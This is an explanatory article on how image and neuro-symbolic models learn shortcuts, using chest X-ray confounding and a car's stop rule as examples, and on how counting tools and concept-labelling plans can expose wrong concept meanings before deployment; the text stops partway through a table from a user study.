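# Using human concept labels to catch shortcut learning when verifying high-stakes models

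## How a model gets the label right for the wrong reason

Shortcut learning occurs when a model gives the right answers on its training and test data, but not for the reasons its developers intended. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes how an image classifier may label cows correctly because of the grass around them, and then miss a cow on a beach. The problem is also called the Clever Hans effect, after a German horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with its hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was reacting to involuntary changes in the questioner's posture and face when the taps reached the right number.

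A model that relies on a shortcut looks reliable until conditions change, which is a serious problem for anyone approving a system that diagnoses patients or drives a car. One proposed remedy is concept-level supervision, in which people label intermediate facts about each input, such as whether a pedestrian is present, and developers train and test the model on those labels as well as on the final answer.

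### Detecting the hospital instead of the disease

A well-documented medical case concerns chest X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and kept images from a hospital network in Indiana as an outside test. Pneumonia was far more common in one collection than in the others: 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images carried the label, against 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The hospital alone was therefore a good predictor of the disease. A trivial model that ignored the image and ranked cases only by their hospital's pneumonia rate reached an AUC of 0.861 on the combined NIH and Mount Sinai test images. (The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random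 negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.)

A network could also learn to identify the hospital from the X-ray, and was right for 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. But the network could identify the hospital from most regions of the image alone, so differences in scanning or image processing probably contributed too.

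The pneumonia network trained on images from Mount Sinai and NIH scored an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined. It scored only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, which suggests that much of the combined score came from ranking one hospital's patients above the other's. It scored 0.815 in Indiana, but that figure is imprecise because there were only 39 pneumonia cases. Zech and colleagues got firmer evidence from a controlled experiment, using training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. Strengthening the link between hospital and pneumonia raised the network's score on new images from those hospitals and lowered it in Indiana. When both hospitals had a pneumonia rate of 5%, the scores were 0.739 and 0.732, respectively. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and NIH 0.1%, they were 0.899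 and 0.641.

Training on a single hospital would not have removed the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two units used scanners from different manufacturers and had different pneumonia rates. The researchers noticed the visual differences only when they inspected the images by hand.

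Newer models called pathology foundation models have the same weakness. Developers pretrain these large networks on microscope images of tissue, and others adapt them to particular diagnoses. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark paper on prostate cancer, reports that De Jong and colleagues tested ten of these models and could predict the medical centre with 93–99% accuracy for nine of them. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) found that classification accuracy fell consistently across models and datasets as the spurious link between centre and label grew stronger.

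The usual test misses such faults because developers randomly split one dataset into training and test data, so an accidental regularity in the training data also appears in the test data. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a network trained to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. The stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons in the other two corners. A model could sort the drawings by shape, by location or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Any of these rules would pass a test on similar pictures. The network had learned to use location, and when the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than random guessing.

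### Models that work through concepts

A different kind of fault can arise in models that first predict named facts about the input and then work out their answer from those facts. The task label is the final answer that developers train the model to give, such as "stop" or "malignant". A concept is one of the human-understandable facts used to reach it, such as "pedestrian present". A concept label is an annotation recording whether a concept holds in a given input. The model's concept extractor, usually a neural network, takes the raw input and outputs a probability or score for each concept. Its inference layer then turns those predicted concepts into a task label.

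In a concept bottleneck model, the inference layer learns from data how to combine the concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes one that grades the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays. Its extractor predicts ten features that radiologists use in grading, such as bone spurs and joint-space narrowing, and its inference layer, a small network, computes the grade from those ten values alone. If the extractor is g and the inference layer is f, the prediction for an image x is f(g(x)), so the image can affect the grade only through the predicted concepts. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an image artefact can correct that value and recompute the grade, which is called an intervention. Koh and colleagues trained the extractor on concept labels, which are expensive. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic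 Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) notes that this cost has led other developers to use machine-made annotations or let the model find its own concepts.

A neuro-symbolic predictor has an inference layer that applies rules people have written in advance, such as traffic law. The overview *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a car with a dashboard camera and the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise go". The common probabilistic version calculates the probability of a task label by adding up the probabilities of all the concept combinations that lead to it. Suppose the concept extractor assigns a probability of 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian, and treats the two as independent. The car may go only if both are absent, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the probability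 of "stop" is 0.92. Developers usually train such predictors on task labels alone, so the extractor learns what "pedestrian" and "red light" mean only from whether the car should have stopped.

### Confusing a pedestrian with a red light

Stop and go labels do not contain enough information to distinguish an accurate concept extractor from a faulty one. The table compares an accurate extractor with two faulty ones. One swaps "red light" and "pedestrian". The other outputs "red light" when either is present and never outputs "pedestrian".

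| In the scene | Accurate extractor | Swapping extractor | Merging extractor | Action under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | neither | neither | neither | go |
| Pedestrian only | pedestrian | red light | red light | stop |
| Red light only | red light | pedestrian | red light | stop |
| Both | both | both | red light | stop |

All three extractors produce the correct action in every row. The same problem arises with probabilities. If the extractor had assigned 0.2 to the red light and 0.9 to the pedestrian, the probability of "stop" would still have been 0.92. Training changes the extractor only to make the correct task label more probable, so it does not favour the accurate version. More data would not help, because the table already covers every combination of the two concepts and contains no labelling errors.

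This fault is called a reasoning shortcut. The task labels are right and obey the rules, but the concepts have the wrong meaning. In the chest X-ray case, the network relied on something irrelevant to the diagnosis, and it could do so because of an accident in how the data were assembled. A pedestrian, unlike that feature, is relevant to the task of deciding whether a car should stop. The extractor may respond to exactly the right part of the picture and still activate the wrong concept, because the rule treats the two concepts alike.

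This shows only that a model can learn the wrong concepts. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) tests how often that happens on a very simple task. The input and the concepts were the same three bits, and the task label was whether their sum was odd. The extractor only had to pass its input through unchanged, and the training data included every combination. For each of three neuro-symbolic methods, the researchers collected 30 training runs that predicted the task labels almost perfectly, and in all 90 the model had learned wrong concepts. The share fell to zero when they built the extractor so that each concept could depend only on its own bit. That restriction was not enough when the task was the harder one of adding handwritten digits and the training data left out most of the possible pairs. On real dashcam footage, a predictor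 trained without concept labels had an F1 score (a measure that counts both misses and false alarms, with 100 as perfect) of 71.4 for its driving actions and 39.4 for its concepts.

When the model also learns its inference layer, as a concept bottleneck model does, the rule it learns can be wrong as well. Bortolotti and colleagues call this a joint reasoning shortcut. In their example, a model predicts whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd, and the training pairs never put an even digit before an odd one. The model can reduce each digit to 1 if it is odd and 0 if it is even, then subtract the second from the first. This gives the right answer for every training pair, but given a 4 followed by a 7, the model computes −1, which is not a valid answer.

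### The same concepts in an ambulance

The confusion becomes harmful when someone reuses the concepts for another task. Marconato and colleagues imagine engineers who take the extractor from the car, which always stopped and went correctly, and install it in an autonomous ambulance. An extra rule lets the ambulance cross a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the road. On its way to a call, it approaches a person crossing the street. Either of the faulty extractors outputs "red light" and no "pedestrian", so the rule permits the ambulance to proceed, and it drives at the person. The rules are correct, and the inference layer applies them correctly. The scenario is hypothetical, but it requires only the original fault and someone reusing the concepts, and *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) likewise locates the harm in later tasks that depend on them.

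The mistake also makes the model's explanations wrong. If an inspector asks why the car stopped for a pedestrian, the explanation will include a red light that is not there. Later training can also build on the mistake. If developers add a rule about stop signs, the extractor may group stop signs under its already faulty "red light" concept. A formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would be a proof about whatever activates the "pedestrian" concept.

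### Why test accuracy cannot reveal the fault

An outside test helped expose the pneumonia network's shortcut, because the link between hospital and disease no longer held in Indiana. But an outside test can miss a shortcut, even one based on irrelevant input features, if the shortcut also works at the new hospital. Zech and colleagues point out that a model for collapsed lungs might detect the chest tubes that doctors use to treat them. Such a model could do well at many hospitals while missing the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

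An outside test scored on task labels can completely miss a reasoning shortcut. If the extractor confuses pedestrians and red lights in the same way in a new city, the model will still choose the right actions there, whatever the mixture of the two. Task accuracy depends only on the last column of the table, where the extractors agree. The model's confidence is also a poor guide, since Marconato and colleagues report that neuro-symbolic predictors tend to be very confident even about concepts they have learned badly.

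The extractors output different concepts, so an obvious test is to check the concepts directly. A single picture of a pedestrian at a green light, with correct concept labels, can show that both faulty extractors are wrong. Concept supervision makes the same comparison during training and penalises the model for wrong concepts as well as wrong task labels. Marconato and colleagues consider it the most direct remedy, but an expensive and imperfect one. A flexible extractor can match the labels on the combinations that people have annotated and get the rest wrong. Concept labels also don't rule out the older kind of shortcut. A bone spur detector could depend on the make of the scanner, and Koh and colleagues caution that such a detector can still score well if the validation data contain the same bias.

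A reasoning shortcut does no harm, and needs no remedy, when an application only requires accurate task labels that obey the rules on data like the training data. The labels are just as accurate as those of a model with the right concepts, and a predictor that enforces its rules at prediction time will obey them whatever its concepts mean. Designs that use the rules only as a penalty during training do not guarantee this, even without a shortcut. For example, if a car must stop for both pedestrians and red lights, confusing the two does no harm until some rule, such as the one for ambulances, treats them differently.

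## Checking which concepts the task labels leave open

A developer or approver can look for reasoning shortcuts before anyone trains the model. They need a list of the concepts, the rules that turn concepts into task labels, and a record of which combinations of concepts occur in the training data. From these, they can work out every way of misreading the concepts that still gives the right task label on every training example. If any of these misreadings gets a concept wrong, the task labels leave that concept open, and other information, such as concept labels, is needed to determine it.

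### Counting the misreadings that fit

In their 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues showed how to count these misreadings. They ignore the pixels and describe an extractor as a map, α, from the true combination of concepts in a scene to the combination that the extractor reports. An accurate extractor leaves every combination unchanged, while the swapping extractor exchanges "pedestrian only" and "red light only". The count is

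number of shortcuts = (number of maps α in A for which f(α(c)) = f(c) for every c in S) − 1

- c is a true combination of concepts, such as "pedestrian, no red light", and α(c) is what the extractor reports for it.
- f is the inference layer, so f(c) is the correct task label and f(α(c)) is the one the model gives.
- S is the set of combinations that occur in the training data.
- A is the set of maps that the extractor is able to learn. For a very flexible network this means all of them.

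The correct map always passes the test, which is why the formula subtracts one.

The count rests on several assumptions. The true concepts must be recoverable from the input, and they aren't if a parked van hides the pedestrian. The rules must give exactly one task label for each combination of concepts. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues add that the task label must depend on the input only through the listed concepts. If drivers in the training data also stopped for ambulances, and "ambulance" is not on the list, the count does not apply to that task. The training labels must also be correct, and the model must fit them perfectly.

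The formula covers only extractors that always give the same output for the same true combination. A real extractor might swap pedestrians and red lights at night but identify them correctly by day, or give each a probability of one half. For the probabilistic predictors described earlier, every such extractor is a mixture of the maps in the count. If the count is zero, there are no wrong maps to mix, so a model that fits the task labels perfectly must have the right concepts. The same holds for any inference layer whose output becomes less certain when the extractor splits probability between combinations with different task labels.

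### The stop rule, worked through

With two concepts there are four kinds of scene, and an extractor could report any of four combinations for each, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible maps. Suppose the training data contain all four kinds. "Neither" is the only combination that means "go", so the extractor has to report an empty road correctly. The other three combinations all mean "stop", so for each of the three remaining kinds of scene, the extractor can report any of those combinations. That leaves 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps that get every task label right. One is correct and the other 26 are shortcuts, including the swapping and merging extractors.

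In general, a task label shared by M combinations of concepts multiplies the number of maps by M to the power M, so the count grows quickly. Suppose the list also includes "green light", and the car may go only if the light is green and there is no red light or pedestrian. One combination of the three concepts now means "go" and seven mean "stop". If all eight occur in the training data, 7⁷ = 823,543 maps fit the task labels.

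Concept labels add a second condition to the count. The extractor's report must match the label for every concept that people have labelled in a given kind of scene. The table shows the results of different labelling plans under the stop rule.

| Concept labels collected | Maps that fit | Shortcuts | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 26 | Either concept, in any scene where the car must stop |
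| Both concepts, only in scenes with both | 9 | 8 | Scenes with a pedestrian alone or a red light alone |
| "Pedestrian" in all four kinds of scene | 4 | 3 | "Red light" when a pedestrian is present |
| Both concepts, in scenes with a pedestrian alone or a red light alone | 3 | 2 | Scenes with both |
| Both concepts, in all three kinds of stop scene | 1 | 0 | Nothing |

Labelling only pedestrians, in all four kinds of scene, leaves three shortcuts. The extractor can add a red light to a scene with only a pedestrian, miss the red light in a scene with both, or do both. It cannot get pedestrians wrong. It also cannot miss a red light in a scene without a pedestrian, because the label rules out a pedestrian and leaves the red light as the only reason to stop.

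Fully labelling the two scenes that contain only one hazard each leaves two shortcuts, but they are more dangerous than the three left by the pedestrian labels. The scene with both hazards is still unlabelled, so the extractor can classify it as a pedestrian alone or as a red light alone. In the second case, the autonomous ambulance from the earlier example would drive at a person crossing at a red light. None of the three shortcuts left by the pedestrian labels could cause that accident. The danger therefore depends less on the number of shortcuts than on which concepts they corrupt and what people will use those concepts for.

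A complete plan needs at least four individual labels for each set of scenes. In a scene with only a red light, the label "no pedestrian" is enough, since the rule then implies the red light. In a scene with only a pedestrian, "no red light" is enough for the same reason. The scene with both needs both labels, and the empty road needs none.

In these figures, each kind of scene counts as a single item. A real extractor could memorise one labelled photograph and misread another of the same kind, so each entry in a plan stands for enough varied images for the extractor to learn that kind of scene.

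### What changes the count

Four things determine the count: the rules, the coverage of the training data, the training objective and the architecture of the extractor.

A rule leaves concepts open when it gives the same task label to different combinations of them. Marconato and colleagues contrast the "or" rule, which is the stop rule in another form, with a rule that computes 2a + b from two concepts a and b, each worth 0 or 1. The four combinations give 0, 1, 2 and 3, so each answer determines both concepts and no shortcut exists. Developers can rarely choose the rules of the road, but they can sometimes train the model on a second task that uses the same concepts. Suppose the training data also record the correct action for an ambulance in an emergency, which should stop only for pedestrians. Requiring the extractor to satisfy both rules reduces the number of maps that fit from 27 to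 4. These are the same four that remain after labelling pedestrians in every scene, because the ambulance's action shows whether a pedestrian is present.

Gaps in the training data increase the number of maps that fit the labels. If no training scene contains both a pedestrian and a red light, the extractor can output any concepts for that combination, and 1 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 maps fit. Nine of them classify the missing scene as an empty road, so a car that encountered it would get the task label wrong as well as the concepts, and would not stop.

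A few well-chosen examples can close such gaps. Marconato and colleagues describe a model that reads handwritten digits one at a time and learns only from their sums. If the training data contain only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, 60 different readings of the four digits give both sums. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 rules out all the wrong readings. The sum of 10 fixes the 5, which fixes the 4 and the 3, and the 3 fixes the 2.

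The training objective determines which maps count as a good fit. Concept supervision changes the objective directly. Another way to change it is to require the model to reconstruct the input from its predicted concepts. The merging extractor would then do badly, because it outputs "red light" for three different kinds of scene, which isn't enough information to reconstruct the right one. If reconstruction rules out every map that merges scenes, the stop rule still allows 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 maps, five of which are shortcuts. The swap is one of these five, because a model can learn to draw a pedestrian whenever its "red light" concept is active.

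The effect of architecture is clearest in the XOR task, where the input is a picture of two digits, each 0 or 1, and the task label is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. An extractor that looks at the whole picture can report 00 or 11 for each pair of equal digits, and 01 or 10 for each pair of different digits. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 maps that fit the task labels, 15 of which are shortcuts.

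If the developers use one network to read each digit separately, it can behave in only four ways: it can read the digits correctly, swap 0 and 1, always report 0, or always report 1. The last two would make every pair look equal, so they give wrong task labels. That leaves the correct reading and the swap. A concept label on a single digit rules out the swap, because a network that swaps the digits would contradict the label. The extractor that looks at the whole picture would need four labelled digits, one in each kind of pair.

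Street scenes are harder to divide into separate inputs. To feed the pedestrian and the traffic light to the network separately, someone would first have to identify which is which, and that is what the extractor is meant to learn.

### Perfect task labels, unlimited concept error

*Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) studies how wrong the concepts can be, which a count does not measure. Its main negative result is that a model can have zero error on the task labels while its concept error is unbounded.

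The result uses log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer. It is zero when the model is certain and right, and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Under the stop rule, an extractor that is certain of "red light only" whenever it sees a pedestrian alone gives the true concepts a probability of zero, so its concept loss is infinite even though its task loss is zero.

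The theorem applies when the rules are not strict enough, which Yang and colleagues measure by knowledge complexity. This is the number of concept combinations that a task label excludes, averaged over the labels in proportion to how often they occur. The theorem applies whenever this average is below the total number of combinations minus one. In the driving example there are four combinations, so the threshold is 3. "Stop" excludes one combination and "go" excludes three, so if the car has to stop half the time, the average is 2 and the theorem applies. The average reaches 3 only if the car never has to stop.

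The theorem also assumes that the listed concepts determine the task labels and that the extractor is flexible enough to represent any relation between images and concepts. It proves that a bad extractor exists, but not that training would find it. An unbounded loss may also be less serious than it sounds, because log loss is infinite even if the extractor is certain of the wrong combination in one scene out of a thousand and right in all the others. The theorem does not imply that most concepts will be wrong.

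The link between stricter rules and better concepts is the useful part for planning. Yang and colleagues also found it in experiments, where the shortcut risk fell as the rules became more complex by their definition. In *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, He and Li (2025) prove that a task is learnable only if a single reading of the concepts satisfies all its constraints. Otherwise, the expected error grows with how much the possible readings disagree. Thousands of shortcuts that differ only over one rare scene may therefore cause less error than a single shortcut that swaps two common concepts.

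Restricting the extractor can reverse the negative result. The overview by Marconato and colleagues describes work by Wang and colleagues on inputs that divide into k separate units, such as digits, which the same network reads one at a time. Their condition, which is easy to check by hand, is that each concept gives a different task label when it fills all k places. Adding two digits meets this condition because 0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on all have different sums, but XOR doesn't because 00 and 11 both give 0.

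When a rule passes, a low task error guarantees a low concept error, but the bound is loose because it shrinks only with the k-th root of the task error. With two digits (k = 2), a task error of 1% limits the concept error to roughly 10%. Good data coverage is still necessary. In the example with two sums, the rule was addition and one network read every digit, yet 59 wrong readings of the digits fitted both sums.

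### countrss

Counting by hand is impractical with more than a few concepts. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduced countrss, a program that does the counting, as part of the rsbench collection of test tasks for reasoning shortcuts. The program needs the rules and the concept combinations in the training data, but no trained model.

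countrss represents each possible map as a grid of zeros and ones, with a row for each true concept value and a column for each predicted one. A 1 means that the extractor turns that row's true value into that column's predicted value. countrss then writes a logical formula that is true only for grids that keep every training label right, so each solution is one map that fits. Counting these solutions is a standard problem called model counting. countrss can use an exact solver for small tasks, but for larger ones it uses an approximate solver, whose estimate falls within a chosen margin of the true count with a chosen probability.

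Bortolotti and colleagues demonstrated the program on tasks with three binary digits. In one task, the label was 1 only if all three digits were 1 (AND). With training data that covered every combination, six maps fitted, one for each order in which an extractor can report the digits. In another task, the label was 1 if an odd number of digits were 1 (XOR), and 24 maps fitted because the extractor could also flip any two digits without changing the answer. Both counts include the correct map.

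With only one training example, the XOR count rose to 192. The AND count rose to 48 if the example was labeled 1, and to 336 if it was labeled 0. The AND counts differ because a positive example reveals all three digits, while a negative one reveals very little. The choice of examples can therefore matter as much as their number.

To produce these counts, countrss assumes that each predicted concept depends on only one true concept, because the formula would otherwise be far too large for current solvers. Under the stop rule, the swap is the only shortcut that satisfies this assumption. The merging extractor violates it because its "red light" concept responds to both red lights and pedestrians. The program would therefore report one shortcut, while the full count is 26.

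For an extractor that processes the whole image at once, as most driving and medical networks do, a direct formula works better. Each combination in the training data contributes a factor equal to the number of combinations that share its task label. Each missing combination contributes a factor equal to the total number of combinations. The formula multiplies these factors and subtracts one. For the stop rule, this again gives 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 − 1 = 26.

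### Checking whether any alternative exists

An approver may only need to know whether any shortcuts exist, not how many. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) presents a check for this built in Answer Set Programming, a logic language in which the user states conditions and a solver searches for everything that satisfies them.

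Their check looks for ways to assign a concept name to each output of the network. The user supplies the intended names and the constraints that follow from the rules. The program first tests whether the intended names satisfy the constraints, which can expose a mistake in the rules. It then excludes the intended assignment and uses the solver to search for another. If there is none, the constraints determine the concepts. Otherwise, the program lists the alternatives.

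One of the test tasks uses the digits 0 to 4 and the sums 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two sums fix how the network reads 0 and 1. But it could read 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2, and still get every sum right. Each of these readings uses one digit name twice. If the user tells the program that each name belongs to exactly one output, it rules out both readings and finds no shortcuts.

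Most of the paper's theory rests on the one-to-one assumption, but ordinary training does not stop a network from using one name for two things, as the merging extractor does. A clean result under this assumption is therefore reassuring only if the architecture or training enforces it. The program can also run without the assumption, and Takemura and colleagues report both results.

Checking only for pairs of concepts that could be swapped can miss other ambiguities. Suppose three outputs must take the values 0, 1 and 2, and each must be one more than the last, with 0 following 2. If the correct order is 0, 1, 2, swapping any two values breaks the rule, but 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 both satisfy it. Fixing one output determines the other two.

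When alternative readings exist, people can rule them out by answering label queries, each of which supplies the correct name of one output. With r possible names and s shortcuts, the number of queries needed in the worst case is at least log_r(s + 1), rounded up, and at most the number of outputs on which the possible readings disagree. For example, suppose four outputs stand for the digits 0 to 3, where the first and last must add up to 3 and so must the middle two. Eight one-to-one readings fit, so s is 7 and the bounds are two and four queries. Two are enough, because naming the first output also fixes the last, and naming one of the middle outputs fixes the other. These bounds count the names people must supply, and teaching a network each name may take many labelled images.

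No method is likely to do all this quickly for every task. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. A shortcut is easy to verify once found, but ruling out all shortcuts can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the task. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, so it is as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. Finding the smallest set of fixes from a given list is NP-hard, so their repair program works greedily. It repeatedly finds a shortcut and fixes one output on which that shortcut is wrong.

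The table gives their results on eight tasks from rsbench. The solver stopped after 10,000 solutions, and each check took about half a second or less.

| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts | Shortcuts if names are one-to-one | Outputs fixed by greedy repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of digits | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sums of digits 0 to 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Sums of even or odd digits | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Digit equations | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
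| Patterns of coloured shapes | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 | 8 |
| Rendered 3D objects | 8 | 10,000 or more | 5,759 | Failed |
| Real dashcam scenes | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | 21 |
| Synthetic driving scenes | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | Failed |

The repair saved a lot of labelling on the digit tasks. But it had to fix all 21 outputs on the real driving task and all eight on the coloured shapes, which is no better than labelling everything. Choosing the outputs at random worked about as well overall, failing on the real driving task but succeeding in 80% of runs on the 3D objects.

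The large counts are hard to interpret, however. Takemura and colleagues used only two to eight made-up examples for each of the four visual tasks. Adding examples can remove shortcuts but can't introduce them, so a full training set might leave far fewer, and a count of zero would be safe to rely on.

### Planning the annotation

Suppose a team is preparing to train a driving model. It begins by listing the concepts and rules and tabulating which combinations occur in the training data. Someone must look at a sample of scenes and record their concepts to fill in the table, so even the planning requires some concept labels. In a simulator, this manual labeling is unnecessary because the developers choose what to put in each scene.

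The team then searches for a single alternative reading, since this is easier than counting them all. If it finds one, it lists as many more as the solver can produce and notes where they differ. Where all the readings are the same, as on the empty road, the task labels already settle the concepts. The team can spend its money on human concept labels for the cases where the readings differ.

Next, the team compares labelling plans before collecting any labels. It adds each proposed set of labels to the constraints and runs the check again to see which shortcuts remain. A company that only wants to reuse the pedestrian concept can stop adding labels once no remaining shortcut affects pedestrians, even if some affect red lights. Under the stop rule, this takes "pedestrian" labels in the three kinds of stop scene. If the company also wants to show inspectors the reasons for each stop, it needs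 the full plan. The team can use the same method to check whether a second task, some rarer scenes or a different architecture would remove the same shortcuts for less money. It should repeat the check whenever someone changes the rules or finds a new use for the concepts.

This gives the team a list of concepts and kinds of scene to label. Active learning, which selects individual images to label as training proceeds, can further reduce the number of labels needed.

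### What these checks cannot handle

The most obvious limit is the number of concept combinations. The real dashcam dataset in rsbench, BDD-OIA, has 21 yes-or-no concepts, which allow 2,097,152 combinations. Many are impossible, such as a single traffic light that is both red and green, but the dataset's 16,082 training images cannot come close to covering the rest. Marconato and colleagues warn that in the worst case, people would have to label every combination to rule out all shortcuts. Takemura and colleagues note that countrss has to generate every combination before counting. The full version of the coloured-shapes task has 18 concepts with three values each, or about 387 million combinations. Their check avoids generating them all by using a small set of constraints, which is why its counts may be too high.

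The assumptions also fail on real images. Bortolotti and colleagues report that countrss works on every task in rsbench except BDD-OIA, the only one made from real road scenes. In medicine, the rules may be missing. A radiologist's grade may depend on features nobody has listed, or two radiologists may grade the same findings differently. The checks also need a fixed set of rules, so they do not cover the joint reasoning shortcuts of a model that learns its own inference layer.

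The count also gives equal weight to all 27 maps under the stop rule, although some may be much easier to learn from real images than others, so it doesn't show which ones a network is likely to learn. A large count is a reason to test the concepts, but it cannot give the probability that they are wrong.

A count of zero does not rule out the older kind of shortcut, such as a bone spur detector that depends on the make of the scanner, because the formula compares true concepts with reported ones regardless of how the extractor recognises them.

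## Choosing the concepts and paying for the labels

Before a team can check a model for reasoning shortcuts, it has to finalize a list of concepts, then find and pay people who can label images with them. Mistakes at this stage can undo a sound labelling plan, because a model trained on bad labels learns whatever those labels record.

### Who proposes the concepts

Some fields already have a suitable vocabulary. Dermatologists describe skin in standard terms such as "plaque", a raised area more than 1 cm across but less than 1 cm high. *SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) used these terms to label photographs of skin disease. Before the labelling began, two dermatologists with five and six years of clinical experience agreed on 48 concepts for the most common shapes, sizes, colours and textures, with the help of a standard textbook. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*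 (Wah, Branson and colleagues) took its concepts from an online tool for identifying birds. The dataset, known as CUB, has 312 yes-or-no concepts in 28 groups, such as 15 possible belly colours, and has become the standard test set for concept bottleneck models.

Everyday objects have no such vocabulary. For *COCO Attributes*, Patterson and Hays (2016) started with adjectives and verbs that appeared within five words of an object's name in two decades of *New York Times* articles. They then paid workers on the website Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare two objects of the same kind and type words that described only one of them. The workers submitted about 300 terms, and the researchers condensed these and the newspaper words by hand into 196 concepts. A driving team could do the same with pairs of similar scenes that call for different actions, which might reveal a concept missing from its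 list.

Language models can also propose concepts, but someone has to check them. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) warns that the proposed lists may contain invalid concepts. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes some automatic methods that produced concepts about birds' diet or breeding region, which a photograph does not show. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, point out that a person can check a few dozen concept names but not thousands.

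### Whether the concepts are enough

The shortcut count is based on the assumption that the listed concepts determine the task label. If they don't, the model must either make mistakes or use something not on the list. A team can test the assumption before training any image model by checking how well a simple classifier predicts the task label from the human concept labels.

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on the bird dataset, training three kinds of classifier on the concept labels people had given each image. The best one identified the species correctly 37.5% of the time, while widely used concept-based models score above 70% from the images. Those models must therefore be using information beyond the recorded concepts. Some of it may be legitimate, such as a shade of brown that a yes-or-no label cannot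 express. The labels also contain errors, so 37.5% is a reference point, not a strict limit on what a model could achieve without shortcuts.

When the rules are already written, the test is simpler. The team applies them to the human concept labels and looks at every scene where the result differs from the recorded task label. Stops that the rules don't explain, such as those for ambulances, would suggest that a concept is missing.

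### Whether people can see them and models can learn them

A concept label is only useful if the annotator can judge the concept from the same input that the model receives. Patterson and Hays removed words such as "stolen" and "unethical" for this reason. Other concepts are visible but hard to judge. Dermatologists call a flat mark a macule if it is smaller than 1 cm and a patch if it is larger, but Daneshjou and colleagues acknowledge that judging size from a photograph is subjective. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), which covers defects in products such as hazelnuts, reports that labels for diffuse features like "uneven tone" can be arbitrary even when an expert assigns them. A written definition with borderline examples helps annotators apply vague terms, but they still can't judge a feature that is hidden in the image, such as a bird's leg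 behind a branch.

Concepts can be hard for models to detect too. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured how well models could detect concepts and classes, using a score that adjusts for how common each one is. The median was 2.3% for CUB's concepts and 65.9% for its bird species. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the concept detectors were simple linear models built on a general-purpose network. Still, it is hard to believe that a model recognises a species through concepts much harder to recognise than the species itself.

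Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the classes they explain, which suits explanations better than safety. If a car's cameras have trouble detecting pedestrians at night, removing "pedestrian" from the list of concepts would only hide the problem. A concept that the rules depend on has to stay, and if it is hard to learn, that is a reason to collect more labels or use a better sensor.

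The choice of images also affects what a model learns. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained detectors for the same 32 concepts on two photo collections. Most of the detectors worked reasonably well on their own collection, but the two versions of a concept had an average similarity below 0.1, where 1 means identical. Labels should therefore come from images like those the model will be used on.

### How many concepts a person can use

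To understand or correct a decision, an inspector has to read the concepts behind it. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how many concepts people can handle in a study of 125 Mechanical Turk workers that cost about $800. Each participant looked at 10 photographs of scenes and guessed which of four scene types, such as "bedroom", a model had predicted. Before guessing, participants in different groups marked every concept on a list of 8, 16 or 32 as present or absent, which changed the score for each scene type. One group had example images instead of a list.

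| Explanation shown | Present concepts that people recognised | Median time per image | Correct guesses of the model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
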